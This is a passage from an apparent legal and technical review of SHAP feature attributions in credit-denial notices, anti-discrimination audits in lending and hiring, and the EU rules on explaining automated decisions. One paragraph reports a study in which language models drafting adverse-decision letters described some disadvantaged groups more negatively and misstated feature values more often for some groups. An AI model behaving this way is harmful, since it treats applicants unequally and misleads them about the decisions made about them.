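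Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten features. They used a neural network and forced the predicted risk to move in the expected direction for six of the features, so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower it. They argue that lenders should do this generally, since a model that breaks such basic rules can't produce sensible reasons. The restricted network separated good and bad risks slightly better on new data than an unrestricted one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

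The reference profile was at the 75th percentile of each feature and had a 1.6% probability of default. The lender refused anyone above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 85.8%, and grouping the features made a large difference to the reasons:

| Factor | Attributions of separate features | Attribution of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue accounts and amounts | 1.850, 0.984 and 1.712 | 4.476 |
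| Age of credit history | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Utilization | −0.001 and −0.024 | −0.018 |
| Balances | 0.028 and −0.201 | −0.328 |

With grouping, a two-reason notice would name overdue debt and credit history instead of two measures of overdue debt. The grouped version is more useful to the applicant, and it avoids evaluating the model on odd mixtures of closely related features. Grouping also raises credit history's share by 0.22, probably because Shapley values divide a joint effect equally among the features involved, and merging three of them leaves fewer to share it.

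The other refused applicant had a 29.4% probability of default, just above the cutoff. The method attributed 59% of the difference in log-odds between this applicant and a very safe profile to credit history and 36% to inquiries, so a notice would name those two factors. That difference was 3.24, but the applicant missed approval by only 0.22. More than nine-tenths of the difference therefore lies between the very safe profile and a barely acceptable one. The attributions fairly explain why the applicant is riskier than a strong customer, but they explain the refusal less directly.

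Nair and colleagues also object to models whose predictions move in steps, because two almost identical applicants can get noticeably different probabilities. They admit that the steps may be small when a model combines many trees. Lenders who took this objection strictly could not use gradient boosting, one of the most popular methods, so the objection is better read as a warning about applicants close to a step.

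### What the law supports and what it leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues examined which choices in the Wells Fargo method the law can justify. They considered what the rules require and why Congress wanted lenders to give notices. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their record or correct a mistake.

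They find that the law favours a reference profile close to the cutoff, for three reasons. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them. One of the CFPB's two examples uses applicants who just passed. An applicant also learns more from the standard they missed than from the profile of an ideal customer. The Wells Fargo method permits a near-cutoff reference, although its demonstration used one with much lower credit risk. These are good reasons to prefer a reference near the cutoff, but they don't make a more distant one unlawful, because the CFPB's other example compares the applicant with all applicants.

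They find no such support for the way Shapley values divide joint effects among features. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are therefore 2 each for credit history and utilization, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. A notice that lists the two factors with the largest values would include only the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

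The omission can determine whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose the reference profile has log-odds of −8, so the applicant has log-odds of 1.5, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 20%. Correcting either utilization or credit history would lower the applicant's probability to 8%, clearing the delinquency would lower it to 18%, and removing the inquiries would lower it only to 27%. The notice would name the inquiries, the only factor that could not have reversed the refusal by itself, and omit two factors that could.

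The FCRA helps a little by requiring a lender that relied on a credit report to tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. But the applicant would have to find the error in the utilization figure with no hint in the list of reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues stop short of concluding that lenders should name the factors whose correction would help most, because this method fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the method would assign no responsibility to either, even though together they may be the whole reason for the refusal. They conclude that a lender using Shapley shares has to explain why dividing up responsibility should decide what goes in the notice.

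They also looked for a test of a notice that would agree with the Wells Fargo ranking. The test replaces many different sets of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and records for each set how far the log-odds fall and what fraction of the named factors it includes. The notice's score is the correlation between the two. With suitable weights on the sets, the notice that names the factors with the largest Shapley values always scores highest. A lender could therefore report an excellent result on this test without independent evidence that it chose the right reasons.

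Two other tests that Shanklin and colleagues describe are independent of the ranking, and they disagree about this applicant. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when someone removes the named factors. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the named factors are kept. Here are the results for each possible two-reason notice, with the reference's values standing in for removed factors:

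| Factors named | Total Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected | Rise above the reference with only these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and either utilization or credit history | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Inquiries and either utilization or credit history | 4.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Utilization and credit history | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley notice, which lists delinquency and inquiries, is the best of the six possible pairs on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, it does worse than the average for the six pairs, a fall of about 6.1. An examiner who used only one of these tests would therefore reach a conclusion that the other contradicts. When the model has no interactions, the three columns are identical and the two tests agree.

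### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

The best-known trial of tools for writing these notices dates from 2023. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested products from seven technology companies, along with open-source methods, on credit models of varying complexity. They checked whether the features a tool identified drove the model's predictions, whether the tools gave consistent results, and whether those results would be useful to people preparing or receiving a notice. Some tools reliably found features that mattered, but no tool did best on every test.

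This is reassuring about gross errors, because it shows that a lender with a complex model can find relevant reasons and that it is possible to tell a good tool from a bad one. It is weaker evidence that a tool finds the principal reasons. In the example above, all four factors matter to the model, so every pair in the table would consist of relevant features, whether or not they were the principal reasons.

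A 2026 simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov suggests that a lender could pass a test of its software and still give reasons that depend heavily on an undocumented baseline. They measured how stable the reasons were, not whether a notice met the legal standard.

### Could an examiner prove a ranking wrong?

A Shapley ranking can satisfy Regulation B. The clearest case is an additive model explained on the score scale against one of the CFPB's two comparison groups, where the ranking is the same as the approved method's. An examiner with the model and the data could recalculate the list of reasons for each comparison group. A lender whose stated reasons resembled neither list would have a hard time defending them, because "substantially similar" refers to those specific lists.

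Even when a model's features interact, an examiner can catch several kinds of mistake without a theory of how to divide their joint effects among them. The lender may have named a feature in the notice that the model never used, or one that counted in the applicant's favour. It may have given reasons from the score when an underwriter made the refusal. It may also be unable to reproduce its own numbers from its stated method, which would cast doubt on the notice's accuracy.

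A notice is hard to judge when it leaves out a factor like utilization in the example from Shanklin and colleagues. The examiner can show that correcting that factor would have led to approval, and can cite the rule against excluding a principal reason. The lender can reply that utilization was tied for the smallest Shapley value of the four, that Regulation B doesn't define "principal", and that the CFPB doesn't require any one method. I expect most readers would find the examiner's argument stronger, but nothing in the official text makes it decisive.

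A lender could avoid much of this dispute by listing as many reasons as the notice has room for. The applicant in that example had four adverse factors, and the CFPB does not object to a notice with four reasons. Naming all four factors would have alerted the applicant to the utilization figure, however the lender divided the 4 points of log-odds.

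## Tests for discrimination in lending and hiring

A lender can give accurate reasons for every refusal and still discriminate. Suppose an auditor asks a firm for a SHAP ranking of its 20 features, and sex ranks last or postcode ranks fifteenth. The firm may present the low rank as evidence of fair treatment, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of discrimination the auditor suspects. Disparate treatment concerns whether the firm uses a protected characteristic, or a stand-in for one, to make decisions. Disparate impact concerns whether the decisions disadvantage one group more than another, whatever inputs produced them.

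### What a low rank can show

In a disparate treatment case, a feature's Shapley rank hardly matters. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB's April amendment to Regulation B, lets a statistical credit scoring system use no protected characteristic except age, which it may not count against an elderly applicant. A lender whose model uses sex has broken the rule whether sex ranks first or last. A small effect can also decide a case. If a hiring model deducts 1 point from every woman's score, while each of the other 19 features moves scores by at least 5 points, sex will rank last. But an employer with a cutoff of 70 will reject a woman who scores 69 and advance a man with an otherwise identical record.

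An exact attribution of zero is stronger evidence, though only about how the program uses that one field. Many firms leave protected characteristics out of their models, so the zero is automatic. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) shows that outcomes can still differ widely between groups. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe and excluded sensitive characteristics from its models, so the marginal attribution of ethnicity would be zero for every applicant. With a logistic regression, the approval rate of a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup was 0.67 times that of the comparison group. Among applicants who were good risks, the subgroup's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. A neural network predicted default better but had a lower approval ratio, 0.58.

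An auditor who looks at the proxies instead can miss a disparity that is spread over many of them. Suppose women score 6 points lower on average because six correlated features each lower a typical woman's score by 1 point. A single unrelated qualification that lowers her score by 2 points would rank above each of them, although together the six lower it three times as much. The choice of baseline can also hide proxies, for instance if a firm compares each woman only with other women.

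The value function determines which kind of discrimination an attribution bears on:

| Value function | Attribution of sex if the model does not use it | What a non-zero exact attribution shows | Kind of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | 0 | The model uses sex | Treatment |
| Marginal | 0 | The model uses sex | Treatment |
| Conditional | Often not 0 | Sex helps predict the score, directly or through other features | Mainly impact |

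A conditional attribution can alert an auditor to a disparity that the other two miss. But an auditor who knows applicants' sex can measure impact more directly by comparing men's and women's approval rates.

Firms that use language models to turn feature rankings into letters also risk treating groups differently. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five language models the top three SHAP features for people who had received adverse decisions and asked for plain-language explanations. The models that made the predictions did not use protected characteristics. When the prompt disclosed those characteristics, the language models explained less to some historically disadvantaged groups or described them more negatively. Withholding the characteristics mostly removed these differences, but the language models still made false statements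 about feature values more often for some groups than for others.

### What hiring audits measure

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

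Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 140 men and 120 women. The selection rates are 70% and 60%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. The same 10-point difference would give a ratio of 0.50 if the rates were 20% and 10%. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This version can miss a disparity among the highest scores, which matters if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

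The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. The city sets no minimum ratio, but federal guidelines offer a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. An auditor can calculate all these figures from a list of outcomes and group labels without inspecting the model, and Local Law 144 doesn't require feature attributions. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found that the city was enforcing the law poorly.

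California's employment regulations on automated systems took effect in October 2025. They ban discrimination through such systems, including through proxies, and require employers to keep related records for four years. They don't require an audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and how it responded to the results. A SHAP analysis could form part of that testing. From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will give people a right to information about the logic of some automated decisions about them. This right comes closer to requiring attributions, but the rules don't prescribe a method.

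An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for such decisions. An older Illinois law on video interviews requires employers to explain what general types of characteristics the AI evaluates. Neither law requires a breakdown of an individual's score, but attributions could still help enforce the zip code ban by revealing when a model uses zip codes.

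Federal law also lets rejected applicants sue over disparate impact. According to the CFPB rule's summary of the case law, the Supreme Court has accepted such claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex discrimination in employment, and a plurality accepted them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing these claims, though private plaintiffs still can. An executive order of April 2025 made it government policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close complaints based on disparate impact alone.

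### The case against Workday

The most closely watched private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2023 lawsuit over software that many large employers use to screen applicants. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software weeds out applicants through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as the employment gaps in the earlier hiring example. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If that is right, the marginal attributions of age, race and disability would be zero. This would help Workday against a claim that the software uses those traits directly, but not against the claim that it uses proxies for disability.

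The age discrimination claim faces more basic problems of evidence. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up this group. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or ranked most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged do not include it. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

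These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear them on 9 March 2027. If they are correct, better explanations of the scores would not make the claim succeed, because nobody can calculate an impact ratio for age without applicants' ages, and an applicant whom the software never scored has no score to attribute to features.

### Rescoring applicants as members of the privileged group

Impact ratios don't identify the individual decisions that discrimination changed. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, a paper from August, tries to find them with a replacement test, in which an auditor changes one or more features to stated values, reruns the model and checks whether the decision changes. The auditor first lists the protected characteristics and their proxies. The method scores each candidate twice, once with their own record x and once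 with a record x′ in which the listed features have the values of the privileged group. Barach defines this as the group with the higher rate of favourable outcomes. The difference is the shift:

$$\Delta(x)=s(x)-s(x')$$

A negative shift means the listed features lowered the candidate's score. If the two scores fall on different sides of the cutoff, the method flags the decision.

Barach didn't have access to hiring records or a commercial screening tool. The main test used census data, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a decision to advance a candidate. A second test used COMPAS, a data set on criminal risk scores. Barach trained a logistic regression on each data set and deliberately included protected characteristics, with sex, race and age group in the census model and race in the COMPAS model. The census model advanced 12.8% of 14,653 test cases, and women's selection rate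 was 0.078 times men's. Replacing the protected characteristics with the privileged group's values changed 8.0% of the decisions. In 0.9% of cases, the model had rejected someone it would have advanced with those values.

In a test directly relevant to low ranks, Barach also tried to detect the changed decisions from the protected features' share of each person's total attributions. This did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.265, because the share does not reflect how close the person is to the cutoff. Protected features can have a large share for a candidate the model would reject anyway, and a small share for one whose decision they reverse.

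The size of the shift did much better, with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups. The 5% of decisions with the largest shifts included 55% of the rejections caused by the protected features. But the shift is less useful than these figures suggest, because it is calculated from two scores, and anyone who has both scores and the cutoff already knows which decisions changed. A reviewer could find all of the affected people by checking only the 0.9% of cases where the decision changed.

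Replacing protected features with their average values makes the same penalty look smaller as more of the penalized group apply. The earlier hiring model gave every man 98 points and every woman 92. A woman's shift is −6 compared with a man, but compared with the average applicant it is −3 if half the applicants are women and only −0.6 if 90% are. The average baseline could therefore miss a woman who needed 4 more points to pass. This is a better argument for the privileged baseline than Barach's, which is that the average baseline could show a shift in a decision that used no protected information, merely because the candidate differed from the average. That cannot happen, because changing a feature the model ignores has no effect, whatever the new value is.

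The census results don't fit the privileged baseline as described. In a plain logistic regression, nobody can score higher than they would with the most favourable value of every protected feature, so no shift should be positive. Yet men's average shift was +7.49 points, against −7.95 for women. Most of the changed decisions were also in the unexpected direction. In 7.1% of all cases, the model advanced someone it would have rejected with the baseline values. At least one baseline value therefore can't have been the most favourable. Age may be the reason, because the paper follows age discrimination law in coding people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged, although they often earn more than younger people. In the COMPAS test, the privileged group's average shift was 0.00, as it should be.

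The method's explanations are weaker than its flags. Barach fits a linear model to the system's scores and reports how much each protected feature contributes in that model. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the baseline values, a shift of about −38.1 points. The explanation attributed −9.8 points to sex, −7.2 to age and −4.5 to race. These add up to −21.5, which leaves more than 16 points unexplained. The linear model can also rank the features differently from the real system when that system is strongly non-linear.

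An auditor with access to the scorer doesn't need the stand-in. With three protected features, eight scores per candidate are enough to calculate exact single-baseline Shapley values for the real system, and those values would explain the entire shift.

Reversing all the flagged decisions raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to features such as education and working hours, which are correlated with protected characteristics. The test therefore measures the effect of the features on the auditor's list. A model that excludes sex and race would pass unless the list included proxies, and the auditor would then have to decide which features count as proxies and which value of each is "privileged".

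### Dividing the gap between groups

Shapley values can also divide a difference between groups, instead of one person's score. Let $f_S(x)$ be the output for applicant x when only the features in S are known. The value function is then the gap between the average outputs for women and men:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_S(X)\mid\text{women}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_S(X)\mid\text{men}\bigr]$$

The gap between women's and men's average scores is zero when no features are known, because every applicant has the same output, and reaches its full size when all features are known. By the linearity axiom, a feature's share of the gap is its average attribution among women minus its average attribution among men. For a linear model with marginal attributions, that share is the feature's weight times the difference between the two groups' averages for the feature. Barach connects individual shifts to a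 group disparity in the same way.

Suppose the tool that advanced 70% of men and 60% of women gives 30 points for a certificate and 20 for five years' experience. It advances anyone with at least 30 points, so experience alone is not enough.

| Feature | Men who have it | Women who have it | Share of the gap in average scores | Share of the gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate (30 points) | 70% | 60% | −3 points | −10 percentage points |
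| Five years' experience (20 points) | 60% | 30% | −6 points | 0 |

Men average 33 points and women 24. Experience accounts for two-thirds of that gap but has no effect on who advances at this cutoff, so dropping the experience points would not change an employer's impact ratio.

A division like this identifies the inputs through which a disparity arises, which neither an impact ratio nor one person's attributions can do. That could matter in Title VII cases, where plaintiffs must generally identify the particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact, unless they can show that the decision process can't be separated into parts for analysis. A plaintiff might use the figures in the table to challenge the certificate requirement. The employer could then try to show that the job requires the certificate, a question the division doesn't address.

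For an additive model, the baseline cancels out of the gap in average scores because it affects men's and women's attributions equally. It does not generally cancel out of the gap in the share of candidates advanced. Suppose the employer raises the cutoff to 50, so that candidates need both the certificate and the experience, and that the two are independent within each group. The tool now advances 42% of men and 18% of women, a gap of 24 percentage points. If the analyst fills in unknown features from a reference applicant who has both qualifications, experience accounts for 22 of the 24 points and the certificate for 2. If the reference applicant has neither, each accounts for 12 points.

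The analyst also has to choose between marginal and conditional attributions. With conditional attributions, if sex is one of the listed features, knowing sex alone is enough to reproduce the whole gap. Sex can then receive a large share even if the model doesn't use it, and that share doesn't help the auditor identify the inputs responsible. The analyst could also divide the impact ratio instead of the difference in selection rates, which could rank the features differently because a ratio is not a difference between averages. With either measure, a feature's share doesn't predict how much the gap would shrink without that feature, because a retrained model may give more weight to correlated features.

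### Credit law without the effects test

Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group without sufficient justification. The amended regulation states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this test. According to the CFPB, a lender can break the law by using neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on protected characteristics.

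Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. Two non-profit groups and two companies filed the first in Washington, D.C. in May, arguing that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic already covers discriminatory effects, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the lower courts in Washington to side with the plaintiffs if they decide whether the Act covers discriminatory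 effects, but thinks the Supreme Court may not.

While the rule stands, an approval ratio of 0.67 is not enough for a claim under the federal credit statute, so evidence about how the lender built its model becomes more important. A marginal attribution can show that postcode lowers an applicant's score, and dividing the group gap among features can show how much of the disparity comes through postcode. Neither explains why the lender put postcode in the model. An investigator would need records showing who proposed the feature, what alternatives the lender tested and whether postcode improved the model's predictions.

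The change may also lead lenders to do less testing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that lenders will stop working with one of the non-profit groups on disparate-impact risk. The two companies in the suit, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical analysis and bias-detection services to lenders, so they have seen the demand the old rule created but also have a commercial interest in it. Alcarva found that such testing can lead to improvements with little loss of predictive performance. Reweighting the training records raised the approval ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and reduced the AUC by 1.1 points.

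Other laws still give lenders reasons to measure outcomes. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict rules. The mortgage industry is challenging New Jersey's rule in federal court, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The suits against the CFPB probably create less pressure by themselves, because the credit statute protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

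## What European law and bank supervisors ask for

European law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, but it does not require a firm to rank its reasons for refusing someone a loan or a job. Courts judge whether an explanation was good enough. The oldest version of this right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018.

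### Which decisions the GDPR covers

The GDPR restricts decisions that a firm bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A firm may make such decisions if a contract requires them, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

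Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Goodman and Flaxman as arguing that it does, and Wachter and colleagues as arguing that it does not. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the law's introductory text, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

In its December 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected the argument that a bureau only supplies a score and the lender makes the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The same reasoning could cover an outside vendor's hiring score if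 recruiters nearly always follow it, but it would be harder to apply if they read every application and often overrule the score.

### What a firm must explain

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as too weak. The bureau told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this did not enable her to understand her score. The score she had received also seemed to contradict the refusal, because it indicated very good credit standing.

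A second court, in Vienna, had to decide what the bureau must hand over. Its expert recommended disclosing the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also recommended giving CK a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether people are entitled to similar information, including the influence of each input on the rating, which is roughly what a feature attribution is supposed to measure.

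The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It ruled that a firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and people must be able to understand which of their personal data the firm used. The right to an explanation covers both how the mechanism works and its result in the individual case. Its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision. A firm can't avoid this duty by citing its model's complexity.

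The explanation must be concise and intelligible to the person receiving it, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, goes slightly further than the provisional English text of the judgment. It says that people must be able to understand which data the firm used "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the difference is probably unimportant, because a firm could hardly explain the procedure it applied to someone's data without saying how it used them.

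Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. The Court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't replace this case-by-case decision with a general rule against access to trade secrets, as Austrian law did. The ruling could help an auditor more than an applicant, because an authority that obtains a model this way can recalculate a SHAP ranking against several baselines, even if the applicant never sees the model.

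### A SHAP ranking against the Court's wording

Consider again the linear lending model and the applicant with 80% utilization and two late payments, whom the lender refused because it accepts nobody with a default probability above 20%. Compared with all applicants, utilization has an attribution of 2.0 and late payments 1.5. These figures identify two inputs that the lender used and show that both counted against the applicant. They do not show what would have changed the result. For this model, a three-row table can do that:

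| Late payments | Highest utilization at which the lender would approve |
|---|---|
| 2, as now | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 65% |

The table is produced by running the model on stated values and checking the decision, so it doesn't depend on a baseline or an output scale. To work out the same figures from the attributions, the applicant would also need the baseline averages, the scale and the cutoff, and the calculation is possible only because the model is a weighted sum.

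When features interact, a feature's attribution can differ from the effect of changing that feature. If the first refused applicant's utilization fell to the reference level, the probability of default would fall to 4.7%, and a lender with a 20% cutoff would approve the application. Reading utilization's attribution of 2 as the effect of that change would give a probability of 27%, which is above the cutoff.

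Decision attributions may be even less helpful. With a 50% cutoff, each of this applicant's three features is assigned a third of the refusal, so the lender could accurately report that they carried equal weight. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a similar explanation, which the Austrian court found inadequate.

The judgment restricts the choice of value function, because a firm must explain the procedure it actually applied, and conditional attributions can assign credit to data that the model never used. The judgment doesn't specify a baseline or an output scale, and it doesn't rule out SHAP. A firm could use exact marginal attributions to find the inputs that mattered, then tell the applicant how different values of those inputs would have affected the decision.

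The Court also noted that people have a separate right to see their data and check its accuracy. This right would help with errors that a US notice can miss. An applicant whose file contains the wrong utilization figure can ask to see it, no matter how low utilization ranks.

Some firms may prefer to send everyone the same chart of average attributions. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted aggregate weights as sufficient. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, which requires an explanation of the individual result. Averages can also mislead. Górski points out that income might carry half the weight across all cases while credit history decides a particular case.

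### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws cover decisions that the GDPR may miss because a human took part:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the firm must explain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similar effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The assessment, including the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing |
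| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similar effects that the person considers harmful | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026. The AI Act treats systems that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk, which brings duties beyond explaining individual decisions. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises these duties. The provider, usually the developer, must document the system's design, logic, parameters and performance, and must give the firms that use it instructions on its limits, on interpreting its outputs and on human oversight.

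Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. That seems right for most personal loans but too broad as a general rule. A sole trader who wants a business loan, for example, is not a consumer under the Directive.

Article 86 will probably matter more in recruitment. If a recruiter rejects a candidate after looking at a score, the candidate may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but could request one under Article 86. The employer would have to explain what part the score played, such as whether the recruiter saw it before or after reading the application and whether a low score ruled the candidate out. A SHAP ranking contains none of this information because it describes only how the system arrived at the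 score.

The EU postponed many of these duties in 2026 through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which is Regulation 2026/1744 according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. These systems include those used in employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Credit scoring counts as access to essential services.

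The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The postponed duties are in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since the original date of 2 August 2026. A firm could reply that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk systems and makes no exception for Article 86.

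### Can such explanations help someone contest a decision?

Before 2026, researchers had questioned whether explanation software met the requirements of European law. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods did not fully meet the requirements of several areas of law, especially on correctness and on stating how certain an explanation is. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars reviewed explanations of an automated decision and found problems with their clarity, content and usefulness for exercising legal rights, though some scholars were more optimistic than others.

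Górski objects that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally complies but the customer learns nothing useful. He compares an automated decision with a court judgment, where the parties expect the judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to describe which neurons fired. He therefore wants lenders to justify their decisions as well as explain their models.

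This is a good criticism of letters that list numerical weights. But a written justification can also be false if its writer hasn't checked what the model did. The Court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so a lender would still need reliable evidence about its model before writing one.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish between changing one's circumstances to get a better decision and showing that the existing decision was wrong. Suppose a lender refuses one applicant and approves a nearly identical one, when both should have received the same answer. One of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for three explanation methods, including LIME. For each method, a conflict between the explanation and a sound rule of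 thumb shows only that the model errs in the applicant's case or a similar one.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision: an error in the applicant's data, relevant facts that the model did not consider, and disagreement among equally good models. As an example of the third, suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random seed. Thirty would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse. Whichever decision the applicant's data support, at least 30 of the models are wrong. If the bank has no reason to prefer the model it used, its decision had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. A SHAP ranking for that one model would not reveal the disagreement.

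Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations alone do not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest, but their proofs do not cover SHAP. They discuss Shapley values mainly in a footnote, where they object that a version designed to compare an applicant with approved applicants relies on predictions for people very different from that applicant. They also seem to ask more of an explanation than the Court does, since the Court asks only that people understand a decision well enough to challenge it, not that the explanation prove the decision wrong. One of their proposals, letting applicants test the model on a limited number of alternative values, fits the judgment well because it would show directly how a change in the data affects the result.

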